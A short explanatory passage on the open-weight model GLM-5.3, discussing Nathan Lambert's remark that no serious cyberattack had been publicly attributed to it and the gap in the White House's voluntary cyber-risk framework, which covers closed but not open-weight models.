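Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer. Because skilled attackers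 could already use other tools, GLM-5.3 might lead to more attacks by less skilled people, which would be hard to trace to one model.

So far, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, doesn't cover open-weight ones. Washington can therefore delay an American company's hosted model for weeks while a Chinese company publishes weights with similar abilities whenever it chooses. Extending the framework to open-weight models would close that gap only for American developers, unless China agreed to something similar.
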